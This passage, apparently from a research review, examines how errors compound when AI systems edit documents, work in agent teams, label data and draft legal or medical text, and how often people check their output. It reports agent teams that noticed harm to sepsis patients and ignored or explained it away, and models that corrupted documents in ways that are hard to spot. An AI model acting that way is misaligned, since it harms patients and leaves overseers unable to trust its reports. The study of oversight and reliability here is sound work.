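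GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 scored almost the same after one round trip but were 16 points apart after ten. This supports testing models on tasks of realistic length.

### Rare, large failures

Most of the damage came from a few large losses, although the averages fell gradually. Laban and colleagues counted any round trip that lost at least ten points as a critical failure, and these failures accounted for at least 80% of the total damage. After the first round trip, 6.5% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's runs and 14% of GPT-5.4's contained a critical failure. By the end, 38% and 55% contained at least one. Stronger models mainly had fewer of these failures and had them later.

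This pattern can mislead a human supervisor. Someone who compares the document with the original after the first few edits will usually find it nearly perfect and have good reason to check less from then on, but the serious loss may not come until the fifteenth edit.

Weaker models mostly damaged documents by deleting content, whereas the strongest mostly did so by corrupting it. Corrupted content is harder to notice, because a ledger with altered amounts is no shorter than before, unlike one that has lost a third of its entries. When GPT-5.4 judged damaged documents that were about as long as the originals, its ratings had a correlation of only 0.47 with the scores from the specialised programs. AI judges also tended to rate damaged documents too highly.

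Several conditions made the losses worse:

- GPT-5.4 scored 91.4 after 20 interactions on documents of about 1,000 tokens (words or parts of words), but 59.9 on documents of about 10,000.
- Removing related but irrelevant files from the model's input raised its score from 71.5 to 77.8.
- Over 100 interactions, its score fell below 60. The losses slowed but didn't stop.

Laban and colleagues gave four GPT models basic tools for reading files, writing files and running code. All four did worse with the tools, by six points on average and by three for GPT-5.4, even though tools let a model edit one line without damaging the others. The models had to read two to five times as much text, and they often rewrote whole files instead of using code to make a precise change. GPT-5.4 used code for 45% of its edits, compared with 10% for GPT-4.1, so the disadvantage may disappear as models get better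 at choosing tools.

### How far the result carries

The paper attracted enough attention that its authors published a clarification, Microsoft's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability*. It describes the benchmark as a stress test that doesn't measure whether users got what they wanted. It adds that the tool set was simple, and that commercial systems can limit the damage with repeated verification and field-specific software. This is a fair objection to using 25% as the error rate of a product, but Microsoft sells such products, and the clarification gives no measurements of how much these protections help.

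The round trips can't show which of the two edits caused a loss, and they exclude work that nobody can reverse, such as cutting a report to half its length. They may also overstate how well the models perform, because in about one step in six a model carried out only part of the instruction, and a partial edit is probably easier to undo.

A more important limitation is that all 19 models predate the leading models of late 2026, and scores were rising fast. GPT-4o scored 14.7 and GPT-5.4, released 16 months later, scored 71.5. A current model would probably lose much less than 25%, but the trend among the 19 suggests that the remaining damage would still come in rare, large failures.

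The simplest protection for a desk is a script, independent of the model, that stores the nine figures before each edit and compares them afterwards. It would catch any figure that changed without an instruction to change it, and it would be as reliable on the twentieth edit as on the first.

### Splitting the work among agents

Developers increasingly give large jobs to teams of agents. The extra agents provide an additional check only if they look at the same thing. *Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield* (2026) points out that agents working on different parts of a job provide no redundancy. If nine agents each look up one figure for a brief and each is wrong 1% of the time, 8.6% of briefs contain an error, the same as if one equally accurate agent had looked up all nine figures.

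Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared single agents with four team designs in 260 combinations of model, design and task. The paper's "error amplification" factors reach 17.2 for agents that work separately and have their results pasted together, but the success rates show that this does not mean 17 times as many failures.

| Design | Tasks completed | Failures relative to one agent | "Error amplification" |
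|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 46.6% | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| Separate agents | 37.0% | 1.18 | 17.2 |
| Agents that debate | 47.7% | 0.98 | 7.8 |
| Agents under a coordinator | 46.3% | 1.01 | 4.4 |
| Coordinator and debate | 45.2% | 1.03 | 5.1 |

A single agent failed on 53% of tasks, so a team couldn't fail 17 times as often. The factor of 17 is an estimate, from the agents' logs, of the extra work that coordination failures caused. Kim and colleagues put the teams' failure rate at 1.1 to 1.3 times the single agent's, a little above what the averages in the table imply. In their statistical model, they also found no significant overall link between the larger factor and performance. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) proves that n agents with independent errors fail at most n times as often as one agent with one part of the job. The teams in the main comparison had at most four agents,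 so their limit under that proof would be four times.

These averages combine very different results on different tasks. On financial analysis, a team under a coordinator completed 63% of tasks, compared with 35% for a single agent. Financial research splits naturally into parts, such as news and company filings, and a coordinator can compare the results before combining them. On planning in Minecraft, where each step depends on the one before, separate agents completed 17%, compared with 57% for a single agent.

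The paper's most robust finding was that extra agents tended to stop helping once a single agent succeeded on more than about 45% of tasks. This is directly relevant to residual errors, which come from models well above that level. However, the teams and the single agents had the same total text budget, so extra agents might help more if users paid for more text.

Teams can also make mistakes that a single agent can't. *Beyond the All-in-One Agent* (2026) tested agents with different roles and tools in simulated companies and found that failed hand-offs were a central source of errors. Sometimes an agent never passed the task on, or passed it on without information that its colleague needed. In one case, an agent asked for code to be tested before it had created the branch meant to contain it.

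### Nobody's job to check

A team of agents can produce work with a serious problem even when each agent does its own part properly. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, studied this by having agents build a program that decides which intensive care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions required the program to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient, but no program could do both. Either one agent built the program, or a manager agent divided the work among eight coding agents that ran on the same model.

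The programs built by teams missed far more patients with sepsis than those built by single agents. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the share of cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team. The gap was 35 or 36 points for two other recent Claude models and five points or less for two weaker ones. The pattern did not hold on a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, where Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at three points.

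Srinivasan and colleagues had another model read the logs and record whether any agent had tested the finished program on real data, noticed harm to patients, or tried to fix it. Teams did all three less often. Coders that noticed a problem outside their own part tended to ignore it, explain it away or leave it to someone else. Social psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility. On the sepsis task, the average gap across all five models was 24 points, and it shrank to four after the researchers accounted for the three recorded behaviours. This explanation fitted the news task less well, and comparing logs in this way can't fully establish the cause.

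Requiring reviewers to approve each coder's work didn't consistently close the gap, even with instructions to consider the safety of the whole system, and neither did a group chat. The most reliable remedy was to have the manager write down what the finished system had to achieve and give one coder the job of making sure it did, with permission to change any file.

The study used only Claude models and measured how teams traded safety against cost, not how many factual mistakes they made. The same mechanism could easily apply to the desk, though. Suppose nine agents each copy one figure correctly, but two of them use an earlier quarter's filing. Separate reviews of each figure could approve all nine. Only an agent or person responsible for the whole brief would be likely to notice that the dates don't match.

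### When one error becomes many

Agents that share their work can pass errors to each other much as people pass on an infection. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) models this with a threshold. An error starts to spread through a team if βρ > δ, where β is the chance that an agent adopts the error from another agent, δ is the chance that an agent drops it, and ρ measures how densely the team is connected.

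For nine agents who all talk to each other, ρ is 8. If eight of them talk only to the ninth, a coordinator, ρ is the square root of 8, or about 2.8. With β at 10% and δ at 50%, an error spreads in the first team because β times ρ is 0.8, which is more than δ. It dies out in the second, where β times ρ is only 0.28. The model's curves closely matched the observed spread of errors in four team designs, although the researchers fitted the curves to the same data.

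A similar calculation applies to documents. Suppose each wrong document is a source for three later ones, whose writers catch 80% of the errors they would otherwise copy. Each error then produces 3 × 0.2 = 0.6 new ones on average, each of those produces 0.6 more, and so on. The total, including the original, is 1/(1 − 0.6), or 2.5 wrong documents per original error.

If the writers catch only 68%, each error produces 0.96 new ones and the total is 25 documents. This modest drop in checking multiplies the number of affected documents by ten, enough to cancel a tenfold fall in the model's error rate. If they catch less than two thirds, the number keeps growing until something else stops it, such as a client who complains. Real documents aren't all used in exactly three others, and people stop copying old figures after a while. But near the two-thirds threshold, small changes in how carefully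 people check matter far more than they do for a brief with one reader.

### Errors in labelled data

Researchers and companies now use language models to label large collections of text, for example to mark which news articles express a political view. Nobody reads the labels individually, and the errors pass into the statistics calculated from them.

Suppose a desk wants to know how many of 10,000 filings admit to an earlier accounting error, and 1% do. Its model misses 2% of those filings and wrongly flags 2% of the rest.

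| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Admits an error (100) | 98 | 2 |
| Doesn't (9,900) | 198 | 9,702 |

The model is right on 98% of filings, but 198 of its 296 flags, about two thirds, are wrong. It would have been right on 99% of filings if it had flagged nothing. The desk would report that 3% of filings contain an admission of error, three times the true figure.

The errors also distort comparisons. If the true rate is 1% in one industry and 2% in another, the model flags 3.0% and 3.9%, so the second rate looks about a third higher when it is actually double. An error rate that varies between groups is worse, because it can create a difference where none exists. Suppose the true rate is 1% in both industries, but unusual wording in one raises the false-positive rate there from 2% to 3%. With 10,000 filings from each, the model flags 3.0% and 4.0%. This false difference would be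 highly significant in a standard test, and labelling more filings would make it look more certain.

*Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) investigated how often labelling mistakes could change a study's conclusion, using tasks such as judging politeness, political leaning and hate speech. A researcher free to choose any model and prompt could reach a wrong statistical conclusion in 96.3% of cases, or 66.5% if limited to top models. Repeating the analysis was a weak safeguard, because the figure was still 56.7% when two prompts had to give the wrong result and 58.4% when two top models had to.

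These percentages show what is possible for someone looking for a particular answer, and the typical researcher would go wrong much less often. The right conclusion could be reached more often than the wrong one, in 95.1% of cases with top models. But a researcher who tries several prompts and keeps the one with the most interesting result may unintentionally produce a false finding.

### Correcting the labels

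If the desk knows the model's error rates, it can calculate the true share from the share flagged. It subtracts the false-flag rate from the share flagged and divides by one minus the sum of the two error rates, so (2.96% − 2%)/0.96 gives the true 1%. This works only if the error rates are accurate. If the model flags 2.5% of clean filings but the desk assumes 2%, the corrected figure is 1.5%, which is 50% too high.

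A safer method is to have people label a random sample of the filings, measure the model's average error on that sample, and subtract it from the model's result for the whole collection. This is a special case of prediction-powered inference. The result is unbiased even when the desk knows nothing about the model's errors beforehand.

Unbiased doesn't mean precise, however. With 1,000 filings labelled by hand and a much larger collection labelled by the model, the standard errors in this example are as follows:

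| Method | Standard error |
|---|---|
| Hand labels alone | 0.31 percentage points |
| Model labels, fully corrected | 0.44 percentage points |
| Model labels, given about a third of full weight | 0.26 percentage points |

Using the model's labels at full weight is worse than ignoring them, because its false flags add more noise than its correct ones remove. At the best weight, the model's labels help as much as about 470 extra hand labels would. This is useful, but far less than one might expect from a labeller that is 98% accurate, and the desk still needs the 1,000 hand labels it had hoped to avoid.

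### Models trained on model output

Labels and answers from one model often become training data for the next, which can then learn the errors in them. The reward model that agreed with 78% of the wrong answers in a set of benchmarks may be an example. A model's labels can also improve the systems trained on them. When Philippov and colleagues had AI models relabel the training data of older systems, those systems improved by several points because the new labels were better than the old ones.

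Researchers disagree about what happens when models train on earlier models' output for many generations. They call a progressive loss of quality in such models model collapse. In the most pessimistic scenario, each model trains only on the previous one's output. The usual reply is that developers keep their old data, and that mixing in real data prevents the damage.

A simple case shows what each side has right. Suppose a model learns one number from its training data, such as the average margin in an industry, and then generates as much data for its successor as it was trained on. The first model trains only on real data. Each generation adds some random error, because its sample is limited, and a systematic error b, because every model makes the same kind of mistake, such as reading the wrong line of the accounts. The table gives random error as a multiple of the first model's.

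| Training data for each new model | Random error, 10th model | Random error, 100th model | Systematic error, 10th model | Systematic error, 100th model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the last model's output | 3.2 | 10 | 9b | 99b |
| All earlier data, real and generated | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.9b | 4.2b |
| Half new real data, half the last model's output | 1.2 | 1.2 | b | b |

Keeping the old data limits random error to about 1.3 times its original size, but it only slows the growth of systematic error, because the real data becomes a smaller and smaller share of the total. A steady supply of new real data stops that growth but doesn't remove the error. When half the data is new real data, the error settles at b, and with a tenth, it would settle at 9b.

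Rare cases can also be lost when each model is trained only on the previous model's output. If one example in 1,000 concerns an unusual kind of company, a random sample of 1,000 examples has a 37% chance of containing none. Later models would then have no such examples to learn from. Keeping the original data prevents this permanent loss, though these examples may still become a very small share of the total.

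The most important difference between this and real training is that developers filter generated data before using it. A filter that catches most errors reduces b. But a model used as a filter will miss the errors it shares with the model that wrote the data, and these are the systematic errors that keeping old data fails to control.

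## Surveys, usage logs and time studies of checking at work

Whether a copied error spreads or disappears depends on how often people check what they copy. Surveys and usage logs cover ordinary work, which experiments can only imitate. Time studies measure how long the work takes with and without AI.

### What people say they do

In May 2025, Google and the Ad Council Research Institute surveyed a representative sample of 1,503 people in the US. *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026) reports that 70% of them said generative AI makes mistakes at least sometimes, and only 2% said it never does.

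An open question then asked whether people check the results. Of the 890 who gave a usable response, 75% said they check at least some of the time, including 13% who said they always do, and 24% said they rarely or never check. A quarter mentioned comparing the results with another source, such as a search engine. Some of the others may have counted rereading the results as checking.

The 75% probably overstates how much people check, because most people know that checking is the responsible thing to do, and the survey had just asked them how often AI gets things wrong. Clear Spark Digital asked more than 2,000 Americans more specific questions. According to Founder Reports' *AI Is Quietly Adding to Your Manager's Workload* (2026), 17% said they always verify information from AI, and fewer than half ever check the sources it gives.

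*The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (Lee, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025) surveyed knowledge workers who use AI in their jobs, and they reported putting less mental effort into their work. According to Kelley and colleagues, the workers also said they checked output against the sources it cited or against independent ones, but that a lack of time limited how critically they could think.

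### Checking only what looks wrong

In the Google survey, 11% said they check when a result looks suspicious or contradicts something they know. This catches a brief that gives a supermarket chain an operating margin of 60%, but misses one in which the model copied the previous quarter's margin, because 3.1% looks as reasonable as 2.8%.

People who check only the answers that look odd also can't tell how many errors they are missing. Suppose ten briefs in 1,000 are wrong and two of those look odd. An analyst who opens the filings only for odd-looking briefs finds two errors and concludes that the model gets 0.2% of briefs wrong, when the true rate is 1%. Some respondents said they had checked at first but stopped as they came to trust the answers. Stopping is reasonable for someone who checked a random selection, but not for someone who checked only the odd-looking answers.

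Kelley and colleagues also warn that users may skip verification when an answer contains only errors that are hard to spot. Their respondents disliked general reminders that AI makes mistakes and responded better to advice to check. Some wanted to know how often the AI is wrong and on which subjects.

### Repairing a colleague's AI work

Founder Reports' *AI in the Workplace Report* (2026) draws on a survey of 2,078 US workers in April 2026. Among managers and senior leaders, 57% said they had fixed or redone a colleague's work that relied too heavily on AI, compared with 38% of workers who don't manage anyone. The figure for managers alone, excluding directors and executives, was 53%, according to the press release, *Nearly Half of U.S. Workers Have Had to Fix a Coworker's AI-Generated Work* (2026). Across all workers, 7% said they had done this regularly, 22% a few times and 16% once or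 twice.

These figures are counts of people, not documents, so they can't be used to calculate an error rate. They also depend on how much of other people's work a person sees. Suppose each colleague has a 10% chance of ever handing over work that needs such a repair. Someone who sees the work of five colleagues has a 41% chance of having made at least one repair, and someone who sees the work of eight has a 57% chance. That would be enough to produce the gap between managers and everyone else, even if managers were no better at spotting problems.

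The survey records a repair only when somebody caught the error, so a fall in reported repairs could mean either better AI work or less careful checking by managers.

One encouraging result of the survey is that 77% of workers said they review a colleague's work more carefully when they know AI was involved. But a good model's draft may give no sign that AI wrote it, so reviewers may not know to take extra care.

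### How much of a draft people change

Survey researchers can also ask people what they did to a draft, which may be easier to remember than how carefully they read it. Epoch AI's *One in five US workers now delegates tasks to AI* (2026) reports a July 2026 survey of 1,106 employed adults. They came from a randomly recruited panel, so the sample is more representative than those of most surveys of AI at work. Workers used 66% of AI outputs unchanged or with minor edits, and heavily reworked or mostly redid 5%.

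The 66% can include both people who checked the output and people who didn't. The analyst in Lijo's example compared all nine figures with the filings and corrected two of them, but made only minor edits. A colleague who changed a word in the introduction and never opened a filing would give the same answer. Epoch AI notes that the amount of editing doesn't directly measure quality.

The same workers said that roughly one in six AI-assisted tasks takes longer than before. They reported saving time on 37% of tasks where AI did part of the work and 53% of those where it did most or all of it. Workday, which sells AI software to businesses, reports that employees lose almost 40% of the time AI saves them to correcting, rewriting and verifying its output, according to BetaNews' *Almost 40 percent of AI time savings lost to fixing low-quality output*.

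### What usage logs record

AI companies can see some of what users do without surveying them. Anthropic has published several analyses of its usage logs, but each measure in them covers something narrower than "checking".

| Behaviour | How Anthropic counted it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Checking facts in a chat | A model read each conversation and marked whether the user did so | 3.7 percentage points less common when Claude produced a document, code or similar output |
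| Asking for the reasoning | The same | 3.1 points less common |
| Letting an agent act without approval | Share of coding sessions with full automatic approval | About 20% for newer users, over 40% for users with 750 sessions |
| Interrupting an agent | Share of turns in which the user stopped it | 5% for new users, about 9% for experienced ones |
| Approving an action when asked | Share of permission requests | 97% |
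| Rejecting a proposed plan | Share of plans | 39% |

The chat figures come from the *AI Fluency Index*, for which Anthropic (2026) analysed 9,830 conversations from one week in January. Users who asked for a finished product gave more instructions at the start and were 14.7 percentage points more likely to clarify their goal, but they were less likely to question the result. Anthropic suggests that a polished document may discourage questions because it looks complete. It also suggests that accuracy may matter less for some products, such as the layout of an app, and that users may check the work outside the chat by testing the code or showing the draft to a colleague.

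The sample included only conversations with several exchanges, so it excluded users who copied the first answer into a report and left. The logs therefore probably overstate how often users in general question an answer.

### Approving and interrupting agents

The figures on automatic approval and interruptions come from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which studied the company's coding agent, Claude Code. At the time, the agent asked for permission before each action by default. Experienced users turned on automatic approval more often, but they also interrupted the agent more often. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving every step to intervening when something goes wrong.

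That is plausible, but users often interrupt for reasons other than finding an error. In 32% of interruptions, they supplied missing technical context or a correction. In 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in others the user already had enough help or wanted to take over. If the 32% applies to experienced users, they interrupted to correct or inform the agent in about 3% of turns. Interruptions also exclude errors that users find or miss after the agent has finished.

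The comparison doesn't follow the same people over time, either. Users who had bad results may have stopped using the agent before their 750th session. Those who reached it may also have been using a newer model by then, in which case some of their extra trust was justified. Among Anthropic's staff, the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3.

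Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of requests and suggests that many click through them by reflex. They may well do so, but a rate this high could also come from careful review, since a perfect reviewer would approve 99% of requests if one in 100 were harmful. The same users rejected 39% of plans, which shows that they do push back when they have a real choice to make, though people also reject plans because they have changed their minds.

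A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips all permission requests, which is stronger evidence of reduced checking. Anthropic published these numbers when it was replacing most requests with an automated check, so it had a reason to stress the weakness of human approval. Because of that change, later logs will contain fewer human approvals to study.

### Success that nobody verified

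Usage logs are least informative about whether the finished work was correct. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions and found that users made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build, but only 20% of the decisions about how to carry out the plan. Many execution errors therefore occur in choices that the user didn't make and may never have looked at.

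Anthropic called a session a "verified success" if a model judged that the user had achieved their goal and the log contained at least one firm sign of this, such as passing tests, code saved to the project, or the user saying that the result was right. A session may therefore count as a verified success even if the user accepted a wrong answer. In sessions that produced code, managers had the highest rate of verified success of any large occupation. Anthropic suggests this may be partly because managers are more likely to say when they are satisfied.

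The share of sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19% between October 2025 and April 2026. Better models could explain the fall, but so could users becoming worse at noticing faults. Someone would have to examine the code to distinguish these explanations, and the study's data did not cover what happened to the code after the session.

### Review time as a ceiling

If someone has to review everything a model produces, the review time limits how much faster even a perfect model can make a job. Lijo illustrates this with GDPval, OpenAI's test of professional tasks. On one subset, an expert takes 404 minutes on average to do a task and 109 minutes to review a result. GPT-5 produces a draft in about 4.5 minutes, which is the basis for OpenAI's statement that models are roughly 100 times faster than experts.

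With review included, the time per task is at least 4.5 + 109 = 113.5 minutes, so the work can go at most 404/113.5 = 3.56 times as fast, however good the drafts are. If a share p of drafts is acceptable and the expert redoes the rest from scratch, the actual speed-up is 404 / (113.5 + 404(1 − p)). OpenAI's researchers set p at 39%, the share of GPT-5's drafts that graders preferred to the expert's own work, which gives a speed-up of 1.12. This choice is cautious, because a draft can be acceptable without being better than an expert's.

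The table applies the formula to better models, and then to the same models with review that takes half as long.

| Share of drafts acceptable | Speed-up with full review time | Speed-up with half the review time |
|---|---|---|
| 39% | 1.1 | 1.3 |
| 80% | 2.1 | 2.9 |
| 95% | 3.0 | 5.1 |
| 99% | 3.4 | 6.4 |
| 100% | 3.6 | 6.8 |

Raising the success rate from 39% to 95% nearly triples the speed. After that, quicker review adds more speed than better drafts do. Eliminating the remaining 5% failure rate raises the speed-up from 3.0 to 3.6, while halving the review time raises it to 5.1.

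A firm can also exceed the ceiling by reviewing less, which is the best choice under the search model when errors are rare enough. Time measurements can't show whether a firm cut review for this reason or out of carelessness. GDPval's formula assumes that review catches every error, and Lijo points out that nobody measured how many remained after review.

### Developers who thought they were faster

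In early 2025, the research organisation METR ran the best-known trial of how AI affects working time. Sixteen experienced programmers listed real tasks on software projects they knew well, and METR randomly chose the tasks on which they could use AI. Davison's *Does AI really make coding faster?* reports that the programmers expected AI to speed them up by 24% and afterwards believed it had done so by 20%, but tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed.

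Lijo re-analysed the 246 tasks and found that the same data also support a slowdown of 24%. METR's 19% is the typical change per task, measured by the geometric mean of the ratios of time with AI to time without it, whereas Lijo's 24% is the change in total time. Suppose two tasks would each take 60 minutes without AI, and that with AI one takes 30 minutes and the other 120. The typical change is zero, because one task takes half as long and the other twice as long, but the total rises from 120 minutes to 150, an increase of 25%. The change in total time is more useful to an employer who pays by the hour. The two figures differ because times varied more when programmers could use AI.

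A raw comparison of total hours gives a slowdown of 34%, but that is too high because the tasks in the AI group happened to be longer. The result is also uncertain because the trial had only 16 programmers. METR's range for the slowdown was 2% to 39%, and a method better suited to small groups gave a range that just included zero. The trial also can't show how often AI helped, because nobody did the same task both with and without it. The data are consistent with AI having saved time on anywhere from 3% to 82% of the tasks.

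The trial's one hint about errors is the time programmers spent fixing their code after a reviewer had seen it. On the 230 tasks where this was recorded, it averaged 14.9 minutes when AI was allowed and 9.7 minutes when it wasn't. The difference could be due to chance, and it reflects only faults that reviewers noticed, so how many others got into the software is unknown.

### Later time measurements

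The 19% slowdown no longer describes current tools. METR repeated the experiment in late 2025, and Lijo reports that programmers who returned from the earlier study took 18% or 25% less time on tasks with AI, again depending on the summary. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) found a speed-up of only 6% in the wider sample, although the programmers reported much larger gains.

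These numbers are probably too low. Many programmers held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI, which would tend to remove the tasks where AI helps most. In its update on the experiment, METR (2026) adds that it had cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which affected who took part, and that it couldn't reliably time people who ran several agents at once. It concludes that AI was probably speeding programmers up more than in early 2025, but that its data were very weak evidence of how much.

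Running several agents at once also makes checking harder to measure. If a programmer reads one agent's code while two others are working, the time can't be clearly assigned to any one task.

People's own estimates remain a poor substitute for timing. METR reviewed Anthropic's internal data in autumn 2026. In informal polls, Anthropic staff estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), and estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before. Individual speed and the company's rate of progress are different measures, but the gap between the estimates is a good reason to be cautious about the time savings that workers report in surveys.

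### Editing replies to patients

Doctors who use AI drafts to answer patients' messages have to check those drafts many times a day. Researchers at Dartmouth analysed 146,000 messages between primary care doctors and more than 10,000 patients, and measured how closely drafts from six commercial AI systems matched what the doctors would have written. Shryock (2026) reports in *AI can sound like a doctor. It can't always think like one* that the drafts often created more editing work than they saved. Many were too long, left out follow-up questions or included irrelevant or inaccurate medical details.

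Training the AI on an individual doctor's writing improved accuracy by 33% and cut editing time by 26%. The shorter editing time is a real saving if the doctor had been cutting unnecessary paragraphs. But the study compared drafts with doctors' replies, and a draft can match a doctor's style and still give the wrong dose.

Less editing could make such an error harder to catch. Doctors read every sentence of a clumsy draft when they have to rewrite it, but they may only skim one that sounds like their own writing. Doctors in Biro's experiment already missed two thirds of the faulty drafts. A study of whether drafts in the doctor's own style help or hurt would need to record editing time and have someone else check the sent messages.

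### Timing the work and auditing the result

Some trials do measure both speed and quality. Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2026) gave consultants a task that looked like ordinary consulting work but that the researchers had chosen because GPT-4 handled it badly. Lijo sets out the results:

| Group | Correct answers | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 84.5% | 37.7 minutes |
| GPT-4 | 70.6% | 30.9 minutes |
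| GPT-4 and an introduction to prompting | 60.0% | 26.2 minutes |

Consultants with GPT-4 and the introduction saved 11.5 minutes each but gave 24.5 more wrong answers per 100. AI was therefore worth using on this task only if correcting a wrong answer later took less than 47 minutes (11.5/0.245). In Lijo's example of the brief, correcting the error takes ten hours.

On tasks that suited GPT-4, consultants who used it were 25% faster and did better work. In a trial by Goh and colleagues, doctors with AI took about two minutes longer per case and scored 6.5% higher on clinical reasoning. Faster work isn't always worse, and extra time may improve the work, so a manager can't tell from a study that reports only time whether quality rose or fell.

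A modest trial could count errors in the consultants' task because they were common. A good model makes fewer errors, so measuring its error rate takes a much larger study than measuring time. To have an 80% chance of detecting that AI had raised the share of wrong briefs from 1% to 2%, researchers would need about 2,300 finished briefs in each group. Someone would also have to check every brief against the filings. At 90 minutes a brief, the group without AI would spend about 3,500 hours writing. By comparison, METR's trial had 246 tasks in total.

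## Records of errors that reached courts, journals and the public

When an error gets past review, the people who use the document usually never learn of it. Sometimes, though, somebody finds the error later and reports it publicly, as when a judge reprimands a lawyer for citing a case that doesn't exist, or an auditor looks up the references in thousands of published papers. These records show some of the errors that got past review in real work, but not those that nobody has found yet.

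### Invented cases in court filings

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, keeps a database of court decisions about filings that contain material made up by AI, usually citations to cases that don't exist. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that it had 2,334 cases in late November 2026. Charlotin finds them through referrals, targeted searches and automated extraction. According to Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*, a case normally qualifies only if a court has found or implied that a party relied on invented material, so an opponent's accusation alone isn't enough.

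An invented citation enters the database only if someone notices it, the judge mentions it in a decision, and Charlotin can find that decision. The Volokh Conspiracy's *In One Day (Mar. 31), 17 U.S. Court Decisions* (2026) points out that some errors are lost at each stage. Most US decisions come from state trial courts and aren't in the main legal databases. The true number of affected filings is certainly higher than 2,334, but nobody knows by how much. Charlotin, who started the database to find out whether invented citations were a real problem, told Robert that there aren't that many cases, all things considered.

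### One brief from draft to sanction

*Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (The Straits Times, 2026) describes a Louisiana case from May 2026 in which several checks failed in a row. A lawyer used Claude to write a motion to keep evidence out of a personal injury trial.

1. A law clerk read the first draft and found fabricated quotes. This check worked, at least in part.
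2. The lawyer asked Claude to correct the quotes, so the repair depended on the system that had made the mistake.
3. The lawyer believed the new version was accurate and filed it without reviewing it.
4. Judge Jerry Edwards Jr. read the motion and found seven quotes that were missing from the earlier rulings or misrepresented them.

The seven quotes may have been errors that the clerk missed or new ones that Claude added during the repair. The judge fined the lawyer $1,000 and ordered a three-hour course on using AI, but granted part of the motion.

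Masnick (2026) reports that after a court caught lawyers for a US campaign group citing fake cases, the lawyers filed a corrected brief that contained more fake cases.

Invented cases also spread by copying. In *Dec v. Mullin*, a lawyer cited two nonexistent cases in an appeal and later admitted pasting them from another brief. Opposing counsel also missed them, and the appeals court criticised both sides, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Seventh Circuit Addresses Counsel's Obligations When AI‑Generated Hallucinations Appear* (2026). Both sides had little reason to look the cases up because they supported a legal standard that nobody disputed.

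Such errors have also appeared in judges' orders. A federal judge in Mississippi issued an order against a state law on teaching about diversity. The order cited a nonexistent appeals decision, misquoted the law and attributed statements to fictitious people. The judge said that a law clerk had used AI and that the errors were clerical. Dechert's *AI Hallucinations Take Center Stage* (2026) reports that in October 2026 an appeals court vacated the preliminary injunction in the case and had the case reassigned.

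A reprimand can keep an invented case in circulation because the judge has to name it. Legal databases have started to label such decisions. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) describes a new Lexis notice warning that a decision refers to citations that may be invalid. A quick web search is a poor substitute for a legal database. Midwest Frontier AI, a consultancy, ran 22 searches about fake court cases, and Google's AI summary was inaccurate in five. The test was very small, but it suggests that someone who looks up an invented case may find a convincing description of it.

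### Why the court count rose and then fell

Legal Reader's *AI "Hallucinations" Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* (2026) reports 574 US cases in the first half of 2026, already more than the 526 in all of 2025. The rise could come from more people using AI, more errors per use, or courts getting better at finding errors. The database can't distinguish these explanations because nobody counts the error-free filings that people wrote with AI.

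AI use has certainly grown. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) cites a survey in which 96% of summer associates at law firms said they used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier. Detection of invented cases has probably improved too, since judges now know what to look for and free tools can look up citations automatically. There is no sign that models invent more cases per use, and they probably invent fewer.

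The worldwide count has since begun to fall. Robert gives 462 cases for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 for the fourth so far. Charlotin attributes the fall mainly to better models and tools. If use and detection both grew over the same months, the fall is fairly good evidence that AI-assisted filings now contain fewer invented cases.

Some of the fall may disappear as Charlotin finds more decisions. The database grew by 879 cases between May 17 and November 23. If the quarterly figures go by the date of the decision, only about 700 of those cases were decided after May 17, so around 175 were older decisions that Charlotin found late. The counts for the most recent quarters will probably grow in the same way. Judges may also have become less likely to mention an invented citation now that it is no longer unusual.

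There is no human error rate to compare with these figures. The database excludes false citations that people produced without AI, and it doesn't record how many filings were correct.

### Invented references in papers

Scholarship provides better numbers because an auditor can check every reference in a paper, including the correct ones. In the largest audit, *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026), Zhao, Wang and colleagues searched for the titles of 111 million references from 2.5 million papers, first in large academic indexes and then in Google Scholar. Some real references always fail to match because of odd formatting or gaps in the indexes, so they used the failure rate from before ChatGPT as a baseline and counted only the excess.

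By August 2025 the excess was 0.21% of references on the biology preprint server bioRxiv, 0.27% in the medical archive PubMed Central, 0.39% on arXiv and 1.91% on the social science server SSRN. Zhao and colleagues estimate that the four collections gained 146,932 invented references in 2025, assuming the trends up to August continued.

The same method covered every year, so better detection can't explain the rise. Nor can growth in the number of papers, since the figures are shares of all references. The remaining explanations are that AI suggested a larger share of the references, or that a larger share of its suggestions were invented. The first is much more likely, because fields whose papers showed more signs of AI writing had more invented references, and models were improving over this period. Greater use can outweigh that improvement. If the share of references that come from AI rises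 from 1% to 10% while the invented share of those falls from 20% to 4%, invented references still double, from 0.2% to 0.4% of the total.

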